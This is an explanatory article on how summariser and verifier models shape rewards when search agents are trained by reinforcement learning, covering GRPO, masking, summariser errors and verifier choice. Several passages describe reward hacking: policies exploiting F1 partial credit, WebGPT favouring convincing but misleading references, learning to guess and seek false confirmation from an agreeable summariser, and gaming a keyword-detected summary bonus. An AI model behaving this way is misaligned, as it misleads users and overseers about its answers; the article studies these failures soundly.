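# Summariser and verifier models in the reward signal of agent reinforcement learning

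## How an agent is trained when other models affect its reward

A search agent is a language model connected to a search engine and, usually, to a tool that opens web pages. To answer a question, it writes a query, reads the results, searches again if it needs to, and writes an answer. *Deep Research* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems, covers agents ranging from those that look up a single fact to those that write long reports with citations. Developers often improve these agents by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. A second language model may assign the score, and a third may condense the web pages before the agent reads them. Mistakes by either model then affect what the agent learns.

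### One question from start to finish

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) includes a complete example. The question asks for the city and state where a singer was born, and identifies her only by her perfume, Curious. The agent first searched for the perfume and found an encyclopedia passage that named Britney Spears. It then searched for her birthplace and found a passage that gave McComb, Mississippi. It ran an unnecessary third search on McComb before answering "McComb, Mississippi". A model trained by reinforcement learning without a search engine attributed the perfume to Beyoncé and answered "Houston".

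The search tool here returned short passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. On the live web, a search usually returns only addresses and snippets, so the agent also has to open the pages that look promising.

The *policy* is the language model being trained, and the *agent* is the policy together with its tools. An *observation* is whatever a tool returns. A *rollout* is one complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls, observations and final answer. Many papers, including *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), call this a "trajectory".

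The agent receives its score at the end and gets no separate reward for its searches. Jin and colleagues used exact match, in which a program compares the agent's answer with a *reference answer*, the known correct one, and gives 1 if the two strings are the same and 0 if they aren't.

### The score and what it stands for

The *verifier* is whatever decides whether an output earns reward. In the perfume example, it is a few lines of code. A verifier that is a language model is usually called a *judge*. The verifier's score is the *training reward*. The *true reward* is the score the designer would give with full knowledge of the case, and it is never available during training.

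A verifier can reject a correct output, which is a *false negative*, or accept a wrong one, which is a *false positive*. For example, if the agent had answered "McComb, MS" when the reference was "McComb, Mississippi", exact match would have given it 0 even though the answer is correct. Many developers of search agents have replaced exact match with the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which measures the overlap between the words of the answer and the words of the reference. "McComb, MS" shares one word of two with the reference, so it gets 0.5. "Jackson, Mississippi" gets the same score, although it names the wrong city.

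A policy trained on that score could score half marks by getting the state right and guessing the city. This would be a small case of *reward hacking*, in which the policy raises its training reward without a matching rise in the true reward. The term doesn't imply intention, because training reinforces whatever behaviour scored well, regardless of why. But training can only reinforce behaviour that appears in the rollouts, so the false positives that matter most are *exploitable errors*, whose trigger the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it.

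### How a score becomes an update

A score of 1 means little until there is something to compare it with. On an easy question it is what one would expect, and on a hard one it is news. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, gets the comparison by having the policy attempt the same task several times. The verifier scores every rollout in the group, and each rollout then receives an *advantage*:

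advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage raises the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the policy generated in that rollout, and a negative one lowers it. One further term limits how far a single update can move the policy, and another penalises drift from a fixed reference model.

Take eight rollouts of which the verifier accepts two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each accepted rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each rejected one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about −0.58. When the verifier can only accept or reject, the advantage depends on nothing but the share accepted, as *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) sets out. If that share is q, an accepted rollout gets √((1 − q)/q) and a rejected one gets −√(q/(1 − q)). For a group of eight this gives:

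| Accepted out of 8 | Advantage of each accepted rollout | Advantage of each rejected rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 6 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | none | none |

*OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on the group size and on the convention for the standard deviation. For example, dividing by seven instead of eight when computing the standard deviation changes +1.73 and −0.58 to +1.62 and −0.54.

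A verdict counts for more when it is rare in its group. If the verifier accepts only one of eight rollouts, that rollout gets an advantage of +2.65, even if the verifier accepted it by mistake. This is one reason why a small error rate can matter more than it seems to. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the extra weight to the division by the standard deviation, which favours questions on which nearly all the rollouts got the same score. It is less clear how much harm the division does in practice. In *Rethinking the Design of Reinforcement Learning-Based Deep Research Agents*, Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared GRPO with a variant that omits the division and saw no clear difference in their search agent.

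When all the rollouts in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the question. Wan and colleagues found that this happened with a considerable fraction of their training questions. They ran the policy 256 times on each question and kept only the questions it answered correctly in 2.5% to 50% of attempts, with a maximum of 10% for a harder set.

GRPO in this form gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, so if the verifier accepts the perfume answer, the needless third search gets as much credit as the search that found the birthplace. *DeepSeekMath* also tested a finer version, in which a second model scores each reasoning step. Jin and colleagues got their main results with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which replaces the group comparison with an extra network trained to predict the reward. They found PPO slower than GRPO but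 more stable. In both algorithms, the information about whether an answer is right comes from the verifier's score.

### Text that the policy did not write

A rollout mixes text from the policy with text from tools, and the update should apply only to the policy's text. If it also covered the observations, training would make the policy more or less likely to reproduce encyclopedia passages that it did not write. Developers therefore mask the observations, so that tokens returned by a tool add zero to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. The practical guide *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes this as a basic rule of training with tools that is easy to get wrong in code.

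Jin and colleagues compared agents trained with and without the mask by their average exact-match score over seven question-answering datasets. The mask raised the score from 0.343 to 0.431 for an agent built on a model of 7 billion parameters, and from 0.262 to 0.303 for one built on a model of 3 billion.

Training applies only to text the policy wrote itself. In *R-Search* (2025), the policy reads retrieved documents and then writes out the evidence it takes from them. Training masks the documents but includes the evidence, because the policy wrote it. If a separate model had extracted the evidence, it would have been masked as an observation too, and the update could not have directly improved it.

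Masked text still shapes the policy, because what the policy writes after an observation depends on that observation, and so does its chance of ending on the right answer. The quality of the returned text therefore affects the reward, and with it the training signal for every token the policy wrote in the rollout. Jin and colleagues varied the number of passages each search returned during training, and the average score was 0.375 with one passage, 0.431 with three and 0.400 with five. They suspect that five brought in more irrelevant text and taught the policy to rely less on what it retrieved. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't distinguish it from the simpler explanation that noisy passages make questions harder to answer.

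### Why other models enter the loop

One reason is the length of web pages. Jin and colleagues could cap retrieved content at 500 tokens because their tool returned short passages, but whole web pages can be much longer. The policy of Wan and colleagues has a context (the text it can take in at once) of about 32,000 tokens, which must hold everything it has read and written during a rollout. Their agent may take up to ten turns, each either a tool call or an answer, and one call can open several pages. So they gave it a page-reading tool that uses a language model. The agent supplies an address and a query, a program fetches the page, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, writes either a brief answer from that page alone or a note that the information isn't there. The policy receives only this output. A model that condenses a page, or the agent's own history, into text that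 the agent then reads is a *summariser*.

The other reason is that answers are hard to grade. Exact match has trouble even with a short answer like "McComb, MS", and a question like "why did we decide that certain words are bad?" has no single string to match. Shi and colleagues note that once agents write reports, evaluation has to move from matching words to checking facts, citations and coverage. People can do this checking, but not for the thousands of rollouts used in training.

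The first approach was to train a model to imitate human graders. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton et al., 2021) trained GPT-3 to use a text-only browser, in which it could search, follow links, scroll, and quote passages as references for its answers. Human labellers chose the better of two answers to the same question, each shown with its references. The researchers used about 16,000 of these comparisons to train a *reward model*, a network that takes a question and a referenced answer and returns a number predicting human preference.

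WebGPT used the reward model's score in two ways. One was to train the policy by reinforcement learning with PPO, and the other was to sample up to 64 answers and keep the one with the highest score, which needs no further training. Both were compared with the largest model after it had learned to browse by imitating people. Human judges preferred the best of 64 answers to that model's answers 68% of the time, against 58% for reinforcement learning. Combining the two methods added little, so WebGPT's best version used no reinforcement learning. Nakano and colleagues offer several possible reasons, one of which is that the reward model was easy to over-optimise, especially by reinforcement learning.

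The references let labellers check an answer against a few quoted passages without researching the topic themselves. But Nakano and colleagues pointed out that this procedure rewards a model for picking references that labellers will find convincing, even where those references misrepresent the evidence as a whole. In one case the agent drew on an unreliable source and asserted that the power of thought can make a wish come true.

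*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a system that passes the user's question to Google Search, reads the results, and writes an answer with a word-for-word quotation as evidence. Raters marked whether each answer was a plausible reply, whether the quotation supported it, and which of two answers they preferred. A reward model learned from 33,242 rated pairs to predict the preference and, as a secondary task, whether an answer was both plausible and supported.

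Training against this reward model raised the share of first answers that raters found plausible and supported from 36% to 46% on questions that ask for an explanation, and from 50% to 61% on short factual questions. Truthfulness did not improve on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. An answer is *supported* if the evidence given to the verifier states or implies it, but that evidence can be false, or true only in a work of fiction. GopherCite's reward model also received only the quotation, not the surrounding document, so it could not detect when a quotation was taken out of context.

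Both systems needed large collections of human ratings. Later developers have often prompted an existing language model to act as judge instead of collecting ratings. Such rewards are now common, though F1 is still in use. Li and colleagues list judge models in their survey alongside exact match, F1 and programmatic tests. Wan and colleagues began with F1, replaced it with a judge that compares the agent's answer with the reference answer, and got a substantially better agent.

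### Changing what the agent reads, or changing the score

A summariser or verifier is an *auxiliary model* when it is a language model other than the policy. Both affect the reward, the summariser by changing what the agent reads and the verifier by issuing the score. Wan and colleagues' agent uses Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite for both.

The perfume question shows how summariser and verifier errors affect training differently. Suppose the summariser leaves out Britney Spears's birthplace when it condenses the page about her. The policy guesses wrongly and the verifier correctly rejects the answer, but the negative advantage applies to every token the policy wrote, including two sensible queries. Now suppose the summary includes her birthplace and the policy answers "McComb, MS", which a strict verifier rejects. The policy had good information and used it well, but the score is wrong.

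The harder case is a summariser that invents a fact, for instance that Spears was born in Jackson. A verifier that holds the reference answer will reject "Jackson, Mississippi" even if the summary supports it. But an open question may have no reference answer, so the verifier can only check the agent's claim against the evidence from the rollout. If that evidence is the summary, it will support the claim and the wrong answer will receive full reward. A verifier given the original page instead may catch the error.

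## Summarisers between the web page and the agent

Developers put summarisers at different points in an agent's work, and which mistakes matter depends on where the summariser sits. *RECON* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) puts one directly after the search tool of Search-R1, the agent built by Jin and colleagues. Each search returns five passages, the summariser turns them into one short text, and the policy reads only that text. The summariser is frozen, meaning its weights stay the same while the policy trains.

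On the live web, the same arrangement works on whole pages. *ReSum* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that fetches a page with Jina, a service that converts web pages to text. The tool then passes the text to Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, which extracts the evidence relevant to the agent's goal. The tool follows the design of earlier agents, including WebSailor, a family of open web agents.

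A summariser that lets the agent state a goal is close to a model that answers the agent's question about a page. Wan and colleagues' page reader answers questions this way, and so does the one in Fathom-DeepResearch, an open research agent. The line between condensing and answering isn't sharp, but it matters for training. When the policy writes the question, training can change what it asks as well as how it uses the reply.

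Some agents have no separate summariser. In ASearcher, an open search agent, the policy condenses what it reads and trains on its own summaries, much as R-Search's policy trains on the evidence it writes. The final reward therefore applies directly to the summaries. *ReSum* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to summarise its own reasoning in mathematics, without any web pages.

Wu and colleagues mainly study the remaining arrangement, which condenses the agent's history instead of a single page. When a rollout nears the context limit, an outside model summarises the whole conversation, and the agent continues from the question and the summary alone. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, trained a small model for a similar job, though their agents also keep the most recent turns word for word. A mistake here can do more harm than a mistake about one page, because the agent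 loses everything it read earlier and the next summary may build on the faulty one.

Two unrelated papers are called *ReSum*. "The 2025 ReSum" means the system for web agents that Wu and colleagues released in 2025 and revised in March 2026. "The 2026 ReSum" means the method for mathematics by Wang and colleagues.

### What RECON's summariser did to the agent

Xu and colleagues built their summariser from a 3-billion-parameter model and trained it in two stages. In the relevance stage, the model learned to pick out the one passage in ten that was relevant to a search query. The data came from MS MARCO, a large collection of queries with labelled passages. In the distillation stage, it learned to reproduce summaries by a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini. The researchers gathered search queries from Search-R1's own rollouts, retrieved five passages for each, and had GPT-4o-mini write about 1.47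 million summaries. They instructed GPT-4o-mini to use only the documents and not to answer the question directly.

The summaries came in six styles, each emphasising a different quality, such as completeness, factual correctness or clarity. Xu and colleagues used the clarity style for the agent because it was the shortest, at 581 characters on average. The factual-correctness style averaged 593, only 12 more, so it would have been useful to see how the agent did with that style too.

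With the summariser, average exact match over seven question-answering datasets rose from 0.303 to 0.347 for an agent with 3 billion parameters, and from 0.431 to 0.444 for one with 7 billion. The larger agent's average context shrank from 948 to 620 tokens, and its time per question fell from 28.8 to 19.9 seconds. It also searched a little less often. But both agents did slightly worse on PopQA, a set of questions about less famous entities.

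It is unclear how much of the gain came from the summaries. RECON's agent could read five passages per search and take up to five turns, while Search-R1's was limited to three of each. Jin and colleagues had found that five raw passages gave worse results than three, so the extra passages alone probably don't explain the gain. The extra turns might explain it, at least for the 7-billion-parameter agent, which gained only 0.013.

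A second experiment is more informative because only the summariser changed, while the budget stayed the same. When Xu and colleagues skipped the relevance stage, the smaller agent averaged 0.295, slightly below Search-R1 with no summariser. The larger agent averaged 0.304, measured at step 300 because training collapsed afterwards. Two summarisers with the same base model and teacher therefore led to 7-billion-parameter agents whose averages differed by 0.14.

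Each agent used the same summariser throughout training and testing, so the difference in results combines any loss in learning with the effect of reading worse summaries during the test. The collapse during training suggests that learning did suffer. But the smaller agent used the same weak summariser and lost much less, which is odd if the summaries alone caused the loss. Xu and colleagues didn't examine what was wrong with the weaker summaries, so the experiment shows that a summariser can ruin a training run, but not which errors were responsible.

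### Omission, invention and answers from memory

A summariser can go wrong in three ways. *Omission* is leaving out something in the source that the agent needs. *Invention* is making a claim that the source neither states nor implies. *Answering from memory* is supplying a fact from the summariser's own training instead of from the page. Suppose the agent looking for Britney Spears's birthplace opens a page about her perfume that doesn't mention where she was born. If the summary gives McComb, Mississippi anyway, the summariser has answered from memory.

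A fact that the summariser recalls from memory is as unsupported by the web page as one it makes up, but it is often true. In training, it will therefore usually raise the reward, whereas a made-up fact will usually lower it.

RECON (Xu et al.) reports that one author read 100 summaries and found that 86 kept the information needed to answer the question. The other 14 lost some of it, typically a name, a date or a number. The agent can partly make up for these omissions by searching again. RECON does not count how many summaries contained invented information.

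The figure of 14% may also be too high, because two of the published failures look like failures of the search tool. In one, the question is about the African footballer of the year for 2014. The quoted passage mentions Yaya Touré, the reference answer, only as one of several players who won the award more than once. The summary says that the documents don't identify the 2014 winner, which is correct judging by the quoted text. In the other, the question is what "HP" means in a game, but the documents are about the company Hewlett-Packard, so the summariser had no answer to omit. The raw passage about Touré would at least have given the policy a name to guess, and exact match would have rewarded the guess.

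The paper's example of a good summary has the opposite problem, because its answer may not have come from the retrieved documents. The question is how many episodes the second series of *The A Word* had, and the summary begins with the answer, six. The paper's list of what the three documents contained includes a premiere date, a DVD release and the plot of a different programme, but no episode count. The count may well have been in the full text, but a reader can't tell, and exact match gives the same score whether it came from the documents or from the summariser's training.

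Measurements of both omission and invention are available only for tasks outside the web. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Self-Improving Long-Horizon Reasoning by Learning Summaries from Local Continuations*, studied a summariser that condenses another model's reasoning about mathematics problems and puzzles. A fixed program extracted items such as numerical facts, grid entries and moves from the reasoning and from the summary, and compared the two lists. Before any training, a 4-billion-parameter summariser kept 22% of the items in the mathematics reasoning, and 29.5% of the items in its summaries were either absent from the source or contradicted it. On the three kinds of puzzle, the share of such absent or contradictory items was between 3% and 21%.

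These rates don't carry over to web pages. Reasoning contains many abandoned attempts that a good summary should drop, so a low share of retained items isn't necessarily a fault. The program that measures invention counts a result as a bad item if the summariser finished a calculation that the source left open, even when the result is correct. So the 29.5% includes some cases that are closer to answering from memory than to making things up.

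One of Cao and Xie's examples shows how much harm a single omission can do. They gave a small model 64 multiplications to do in order and cut off its reasoning in the middle of the thirteenth. The untrained summariser passed on only the current product. The model finished that multiplication, treated it as the whole task and stopped, leaving 51 problems undone. A trained summariser added that problems 1 to 12 were done, and the model got 63 of the 64 right.

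### How these errors weaken the reward for good searching

Suppose that only one page answers a question and that, with a perfect summariser, an agent always earns a reward of 1 if it opens that page and 0 if it opens a wrong one. The difference in expected reward between opening the right page and opening a wrong one is then 1.

If the summariser omits the answer 20% of the time when it reads the right page, and supplies the answer from memory 30% of the time when it reads a wrong one, the right page leads to reward 80% of the time and a wrong page 30% of the time. The difference therefore falls from 1 to 0.5. Omission lowers it by 0.2 and answering from memory by 0.3.

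GRPO passes the summariser's errors on to the policy. In a large group in which half the rollouts opened the right page, the mean reward is 0.55 and the standard deviation is about 0.50. Rollouts with the right page get an average advantage of +0.50, where a perfect summariser would have given them +1. Some rollouts get an advantage with the wrong sign: one that opened the right page and met an omission gets −1.11, and one that opened a wrong page and got the answer anyway gets +0.90. In a comparison of one rollout of each kind, the one that opened the right page earns more 56% of the time, ties 38% of the time, and earns less 6% of the time. Training would still favour the right page, but more slowly than with a perfect summariser.

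A more capable summariser could make this worse. Suppose it omits less from each page and recalls more from its training data, so that the right page succeeds 95% of the time and a wrong page 60%. The average reward rises from 0.55 to 0.775, but the difference in reward between right and wrong pages shrinks to 0.35, so the policy would learn less about choosing pages. This weakness would show up later, on questions about events after the summariser's training data ends, or when a developer substitutes a cheaper summariser with less knowledge.

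Requests that already name an answer are more difficult. Suppose the agent has the perfume page open and sends the request "Does this page confirm that Spears was born in McComb?" The page doesn't mention it, but a summariser biased towards agreement replies that it does. The agent stops searching and answers McComb, and a verifier with the reference answer gives it full reward, although the answer came entirely from the policy's memory. If the request had named Jackson instead, the summariser might have confirmed that too, and the verifier would have rejected the answer.

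A reference answer gives some protection, because it penalises the policy for wrong guesses, but the protection is incomplete. Let *g* be the chance that the agent's guess is right, and *s* the chance that the agent would reach the right answer if the summariser correctly reported that the page doesn't give the answer. If the summariser always confirms the guess, guessing earns an average reward of *g* and continuing to search earns *s*, and training favours whichever is larger. With *g* at 0.4 and *s* at 0.3, training would teach the policy to guess and ask for confirmation, even though 60% of the confirmations would be false. A verifier that has no reference answer and treats the summary as evidence would offer even less protection.

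This reasoning uses invented numbers. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how often a summariser answers from memory or agrees with a suggestion. A simple test would be to delete the answer from a page, send the page to the summariser once with a neutral question and once with a question that includes a suspected answer, and count how often it reports finding support. Wan and colleagues' page reader can reply that the information isn't there, and this test would show how reliably it does so.

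### Changing the summariser while the agent stays the same

If the summariser contributes its own knowledge or reasoning, an agent's score should depend heavily on which summariser it has. Wu and colleagues tested three WebSailor agents that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, and changed only the model that condensed their history. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general assistants, averaged over three attempts.

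| What happens to the history | 3B agent | 7B agent | 30B agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in full until the context runs out | 25.6 | 31.7 | 45.0 |
| Cut to the most recent text | 27.2 | 33.0 | 40.1 |
| Condensed by Qwen3-30B | 27.5 | 34.6 | 45.6 |
| Condensed by ReSumTool-30B | 35.3 | 40.5 | 47.3 |
| Condensed by Qwen3-235B | 32.4 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| Condensed by DeepSeek-R1-671B | 39.2 | 41.1 | 49.2 |
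| Condensed by GPT-OSS-120B | 40.5 | 42.4 | 51.5 |

Wu and colleagues made their own summariser, ReSumTool-30B, by training Qwen3-30B on more than 9,000 summaries that GPT-OSS-120B had written of WebSailor's searches. That training alone raised the smallest agent's score by almost eight points.

The choice of summariser moved the smallest agent's score by 13 points and the largest agent's by about six. With 103 questions, a difference of a few points could be chance, but 13 points is a large difference. Weak agents may benefit more from clear text, or the summariser may have been doing part of the agent's work. Wu and colleagues expect their summary tool to reason over the history, identify gaps and propose next steps, which goes well beyond condensing. A strong model given those instructions could easily add its own conclusions, including remembered ones, and the scores don't separate these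 from faithful summaries.

They then trained the agents on 1,000 questions using a version of GRPO adapted to summaries. The summaries divide each rollout into segments. A judge compares the final answer with the reference answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0, and every segment of the rollout receives the same advantage. The outside summariser stays fixed, but the policy can learn to work with it by gathering information that the summariser keeps and by reasoning well from the summaries.

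For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained the same agents with ordinary GRPO, without summaries, and gave them summaries only in the test. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web, the 7-billion-parameter agent scored 8.5% after ordinary training and 12.3% after training with summaries. On the Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 29.3% after ordinary training and 33.3% after training with summaries. On GAIA, the 30-billion-parameter agent scored 48.5% either way, and the 3-billion-parameter agent did slightly worse after training with summaries.

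Training with summaries therefore seems to help more often than not. If so, a policy may also adapt to one particular summariser, and could lose some of its skill when a developer replaces that summariser. The comparison doesn't test this, because no agent in it was trained with one summariser and tested with another.

Zhang and colleagues come close to such a test. They compared summarisers on agents trained by reinforcement learning for search and for software engineering. On DeepSearchQA, a benchmark of demanding web searches, reinforcement learning raised the F1 score from 0.44 to 0.57 for agents that summarised their own history, from 0.48 to 0.55 for agents with SumOne, and from 0.29 to 0.41 for agents with an untrained model of 2 billion parameters. Self-summary thus overtook SumOne. But Zhang and colleagues don't make clear whether each agent had trained with the summariser it used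 in the test. If it had, the result shows that agents adapt to their summarisers, but if all the agents came from one training run, it shows how well a single trained agent copes with a change of summariser.

### Which reward to train the summariser on

An obvious response to these problems is to train the summariser, which requires choosing what to reward. Four signals are in use: whether someone could rebuild the original from the summary, how a judge rates the summary, whether the summary leads to the same next steps as the original, and whether the agent's final answer earns reward.

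Zhang and colleagues used reconstruction. They split the part of the history due for removal into blocks of about 512 tokens and hide half of them. The summariser, which has seen everything, writes its summary. A frozen model of 9 billion parameters then tries to rewrite the hidden blocks from the summary and the text that is still visible. A judge compares each attempt with the original block and scores its recall (how much of the original it recovered) and its precision (how much of the attempt the original supports). The reward is

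reward = average over hidden blocks of (recall + precision) − λ × (summary length / maximum length)

The last term stops the summariser from copying everything, and a λ of 0.1 worked best. GRPO then compares eight summaries of the same history. This training doesn't require an agent to finish a task or anyone to supply a reference answer.

Zhang and colleagues compared this with a more direct reward, a judge's rating of the summary itself, keeping the base model, training data and length penalty the same. Besides DeepSearchQA, they used SWE-bench Verified, in which an agent repairs real software, and LongMemEval-S, a set of questions about long conversation histories.

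| Training of the 2B summariser | DeepSearchQA (F1) | SWE-bench Verified (share solved) | LongMemEval-S (overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| Judge's rating | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Full history, no summary | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

Reconstruction did better on all three, and training on the judge's rating lowered the memory test score below that of the untrained model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that asking a judge to rate a whole summary is too vague, while reconstruction checks whether particular information is still there. This is plausible, but the results varied by type of question. On questions about facts that had changed during the conversations, the summariser trained on ratings scored 0.71, compared with 0.43 for the one trained on reconstruction. On questions that combine several conversations, the ratings-trained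 summariser scored 0.14, compared with 0.51 for the untrained model. So the judge's ratings seem to have rewarded keeping some kinds of information more than others, which an average score can hide.

SumOne came within 0.04 of the full history's score on both agent tasks, at about a quarter of the cost or less, but on the memory test it scored 0.47 against the full history's 0.77. A summary can therefore be good enough for the current task and still leave out much of what someone might ask about later.

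Reconstruction also has a version of the memory problem. If the model that rebuilds the hidden text can fill in a well-known fact from its own knowledge, the summariser loses no reward by leaving the fact out, and an agent with less knowledge will then miss it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the abilities of the reconstructor and the judge may affect the result. Precision gives some protection against invention, because a false claim in the summary is likely to reappear in the reconstruction, where the judge can compare it with the original.

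CoMem, another summariser from 2026, earns reward when the agent takes a similar action after reading the summary as it does after reading the full history, according to Cao and Xie. This rewards the summariser only for keeping what the agent will use, whereas reconstruction treats all the hidden text as worth keeping. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents with CoMem scored 0.32 on DeepSearchQA and 0.57 on SWE-bench Verified, which was far behind SumOne in search and close to it in software.

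Cao and Xie's own reward works at the level of single tokens. A frozen model, the solver, first produces 4,096 tokens of reasoning about a problem, and then eight continuations of that reasoning. The summariser condenses all but the last 128 tokens. The reward depends on how well the solver can still predict its own continuations when it sees the summary in place of the full text. For each token *y* of a continuation,

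Δ = log P(*y* given the summary) − log P(*y* given the full reasoning)

If the full reasoning makes a token 80% likely and the summary makes it 40% likely, Δ is log 0.5, or about −0.69. If the summary makes the token more likely than the full text does, Δ counts as zero, so gains on some tokens can't cancel losses on others. The reward is a weighted average of the Δ values, and its maximum is zero.

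Much of what a model writes next depends on its last few sentences, so plain averaging strongly favoured summaries that copied the end of the reasoning. Cao and Xie therefore give weight only to tokens that are easier to predict from the full reasoning than from its last 640 tokens alone, so that a summary gains by recovering earlier information. They also subtract 1 from the reward if the summary is cut off at its 512-token limit.

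That last term, the length penalty, was harmful by itself. In one experiment, a 4-billion-parameter solver worked on problems from the 2024 to 2026 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. It got 53.4% right with no summaries, 55.3% with an untrained summariser, and 59.3% with a summariser trained on the full reward. When Cao and Xie trained the summariser on the length penalty alone, accuracy fell to 48.1%, lower than with no summaries. This summariser's outputs were much shorter, with a median of 139 tokens against 419 after training on the full reward, and only 1.7% of them reached the limit.

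The full reward appears to have done more than stop summaries from breaking off. When Cao and Xie asked the untrained model for shorter summaries and gave it a higher limit, fewer summaries broke off, but accuracy stayed at 54.6%. The training also reduced errors in the summaries. On the mathematics reasoning, the share of bad items fell from 29.5% to 6.8%, while the share of source items retained rose from 22% to 27%.

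How much of this applies to search agents is uncertain. In mathematics, a solver can often work out again what a summary has dropped. Cao and Xie suggest this may be why the trained summariser's advantage over the untrained one disappeared on the mathematics problems with a budget of 128,000 tokens, four times the usual one. In the task with 64 multiplications, keeping only the last 256 tokens gave 74.0% correct answers, compared with 72.9% for the untrained summariser and 82.2% for the trained one. A search agent can't work out a fact it has forgotten, such as a birthplace, and on DeepSearchQA, Zhang and colleagues found that dropping the oldest text reduced F1 from 0.52 to 0.16.

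In practice, the next-step rewards also need a model that behaves well when it reads the full original, because its behaviour is the standard. Cao and Xie chose short stretches of reasoning for this reason. A policy that fails to follow a long web page can't provide that standard, and a summary that preserves its behaviour would also preserve its oversights.

The agent's final reward measures the result the developer wants, so the developer needs no separate standard for judging summaries. But it measures the quality of the summary poorly, because an excellent summary receives no reward if the policy then reasons badly, and a poor one receives full reward if the policy guesses well. Xu and colleagues kept their summariser frozen because, they argue, training it together with the policy destabilises PPO, but they report no experiment with joint training.

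Training the summariser on the final reward would also encourage it to answer from memory. In the worked example, the summariser raised the reward on wrong pages from 0 to 30% by supplying facts that weren't there. The same training would encourage it to agree with a suspected answer whenever the suspicion tends to be right. Training on reconstruction would not directly encourage either behaviour. The problem is milder if the policy writes its own summaries, as in ASearcher, because the policy still has whatever it remembers after training ends.

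ReSum (2026) applies the final reward to a policy that summarises its own reasoning. Wang and colleagues find places where the model writes a phrase such as "in summary" unprompted, remove the phrase, and let the model continue. At other places they insert such a phrase. Comparing continuations with and without the phrase shows whether the summary helped. A correct answer earns 1, and a rollout with summaries earns up to 0.2 more, whether or not its answer is correct. This bonus looks risky because keyword matching detects the summaries, so a policy could write the phrase without summarising anything. Averaging the bonus over the summaries in a rollout at least removes the incentive to write many of them. On six sets of mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.6%, against 37.6% with ordinary GRPO, and Wang and colleagues report that rollouts became 18.6% shorter.

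They also offer a theoretical argument that summaries do no harm. Let *H* be the text so far, *S(H)* the text with the summary, and *p\** the target distribution over continuations of a question *q*. They define the compression error as

Δ = KL( *p\**(· given *q*, *H*) ‖ *p\**(· given *q*, *S(H)*) )

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The proposition has two assumptions. The summary must be faithful, meaning that Δ is no larger than some small δ, and the reward must be stable, meaning that a small change in the distribution of continuations changes it only a little. Under these assumptions, the proposition states, summarising does not lower the expected reward, and raises it if the removed text was mostly redundant.

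The argument depends mostly on its first assumption, which rules out harmful omissions and inventions from the start. Even then, closeness alone limits how much the expected reward can change but doesn't determine whether it rises or falls. For a reward between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality allows a change of up to √(δ/2) in either direction if the distributions cover whole continuations, which is 0.1 when δ is 0.02. Concluding that there is "no loss" also requires that redundant text hurts the model's performance. Cao and Xie's multiplication task supports this for mathematics, since the model got only 46.9% of the products right with its full reasoning in view, fewer than with any of the shortened versions.

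Wang and colleagues define *S(H)* as the existing text with the summary added, so the model can still look back at what it wrote. But an agent with a separate page summariser never sees the original page. If the summary omits Spears's birthplace, the agent has to notice that something is missing and search again.

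## Verifiers that compare the answer with a known answer

When a question has a short known answer, the verifier checks whether the agent's final answer matches it, usually with the question as additional input. The verifier doesn't receive the searches, pages or summaries that led to the agent's answer, so a false summary can't directly affect its verdict. It also gives no credit for good research.

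### One answer phrased three ways

Suppose a question asks for a composer's date of birth, and the reference answer is "2 June 1943". The table shows the rewards for three correct phrasings and one wrong date, and the GRPO advantages if the four answers formed one group. It assumes a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Agent's answer | Exact match | F1 | Judge | Advantage with F1 | Advantage with judge |
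|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2, 1943 | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | +1.70 | +0.58 |
| 2nd of June, 1943 | 0 | 0.57 | 1 | −0.81 | +0.58 |
| He was born on 2 June 1943 | 0 | 0.60 | 1 | −0.64 | +0.58 |
| June 3, 1943 (wrong) | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | −0.25 | −1.73 |

Exact match gives every answer 0, so the policy learns nothing from the group. F1 ignores word order and gives the first phrasing a score of 1, but it scores the next two lower because they add or change words. The answer with the wrong date scores higher than both, so training would discourage two correct answers more strongly than the wrong one.

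Wan and colleagues compared F1 scores with a judge's verdicts on 1,176 answers and found that F1 scored some wrong answers too high and some correct answers too low. It gave 0.67 to the wrong date "June 3, 1943", and a perfect score to an answer that confused the even integers with the integers modulo 2, two sets that mathematicians write with the same symbols in a different arrangement. It gave 0 to "Second" where the reference was "2", and to "56,000" where the reference was "56000". The last error probably occurred because the program replaced the comma with a space; deleting the comma would have given a score of 1.

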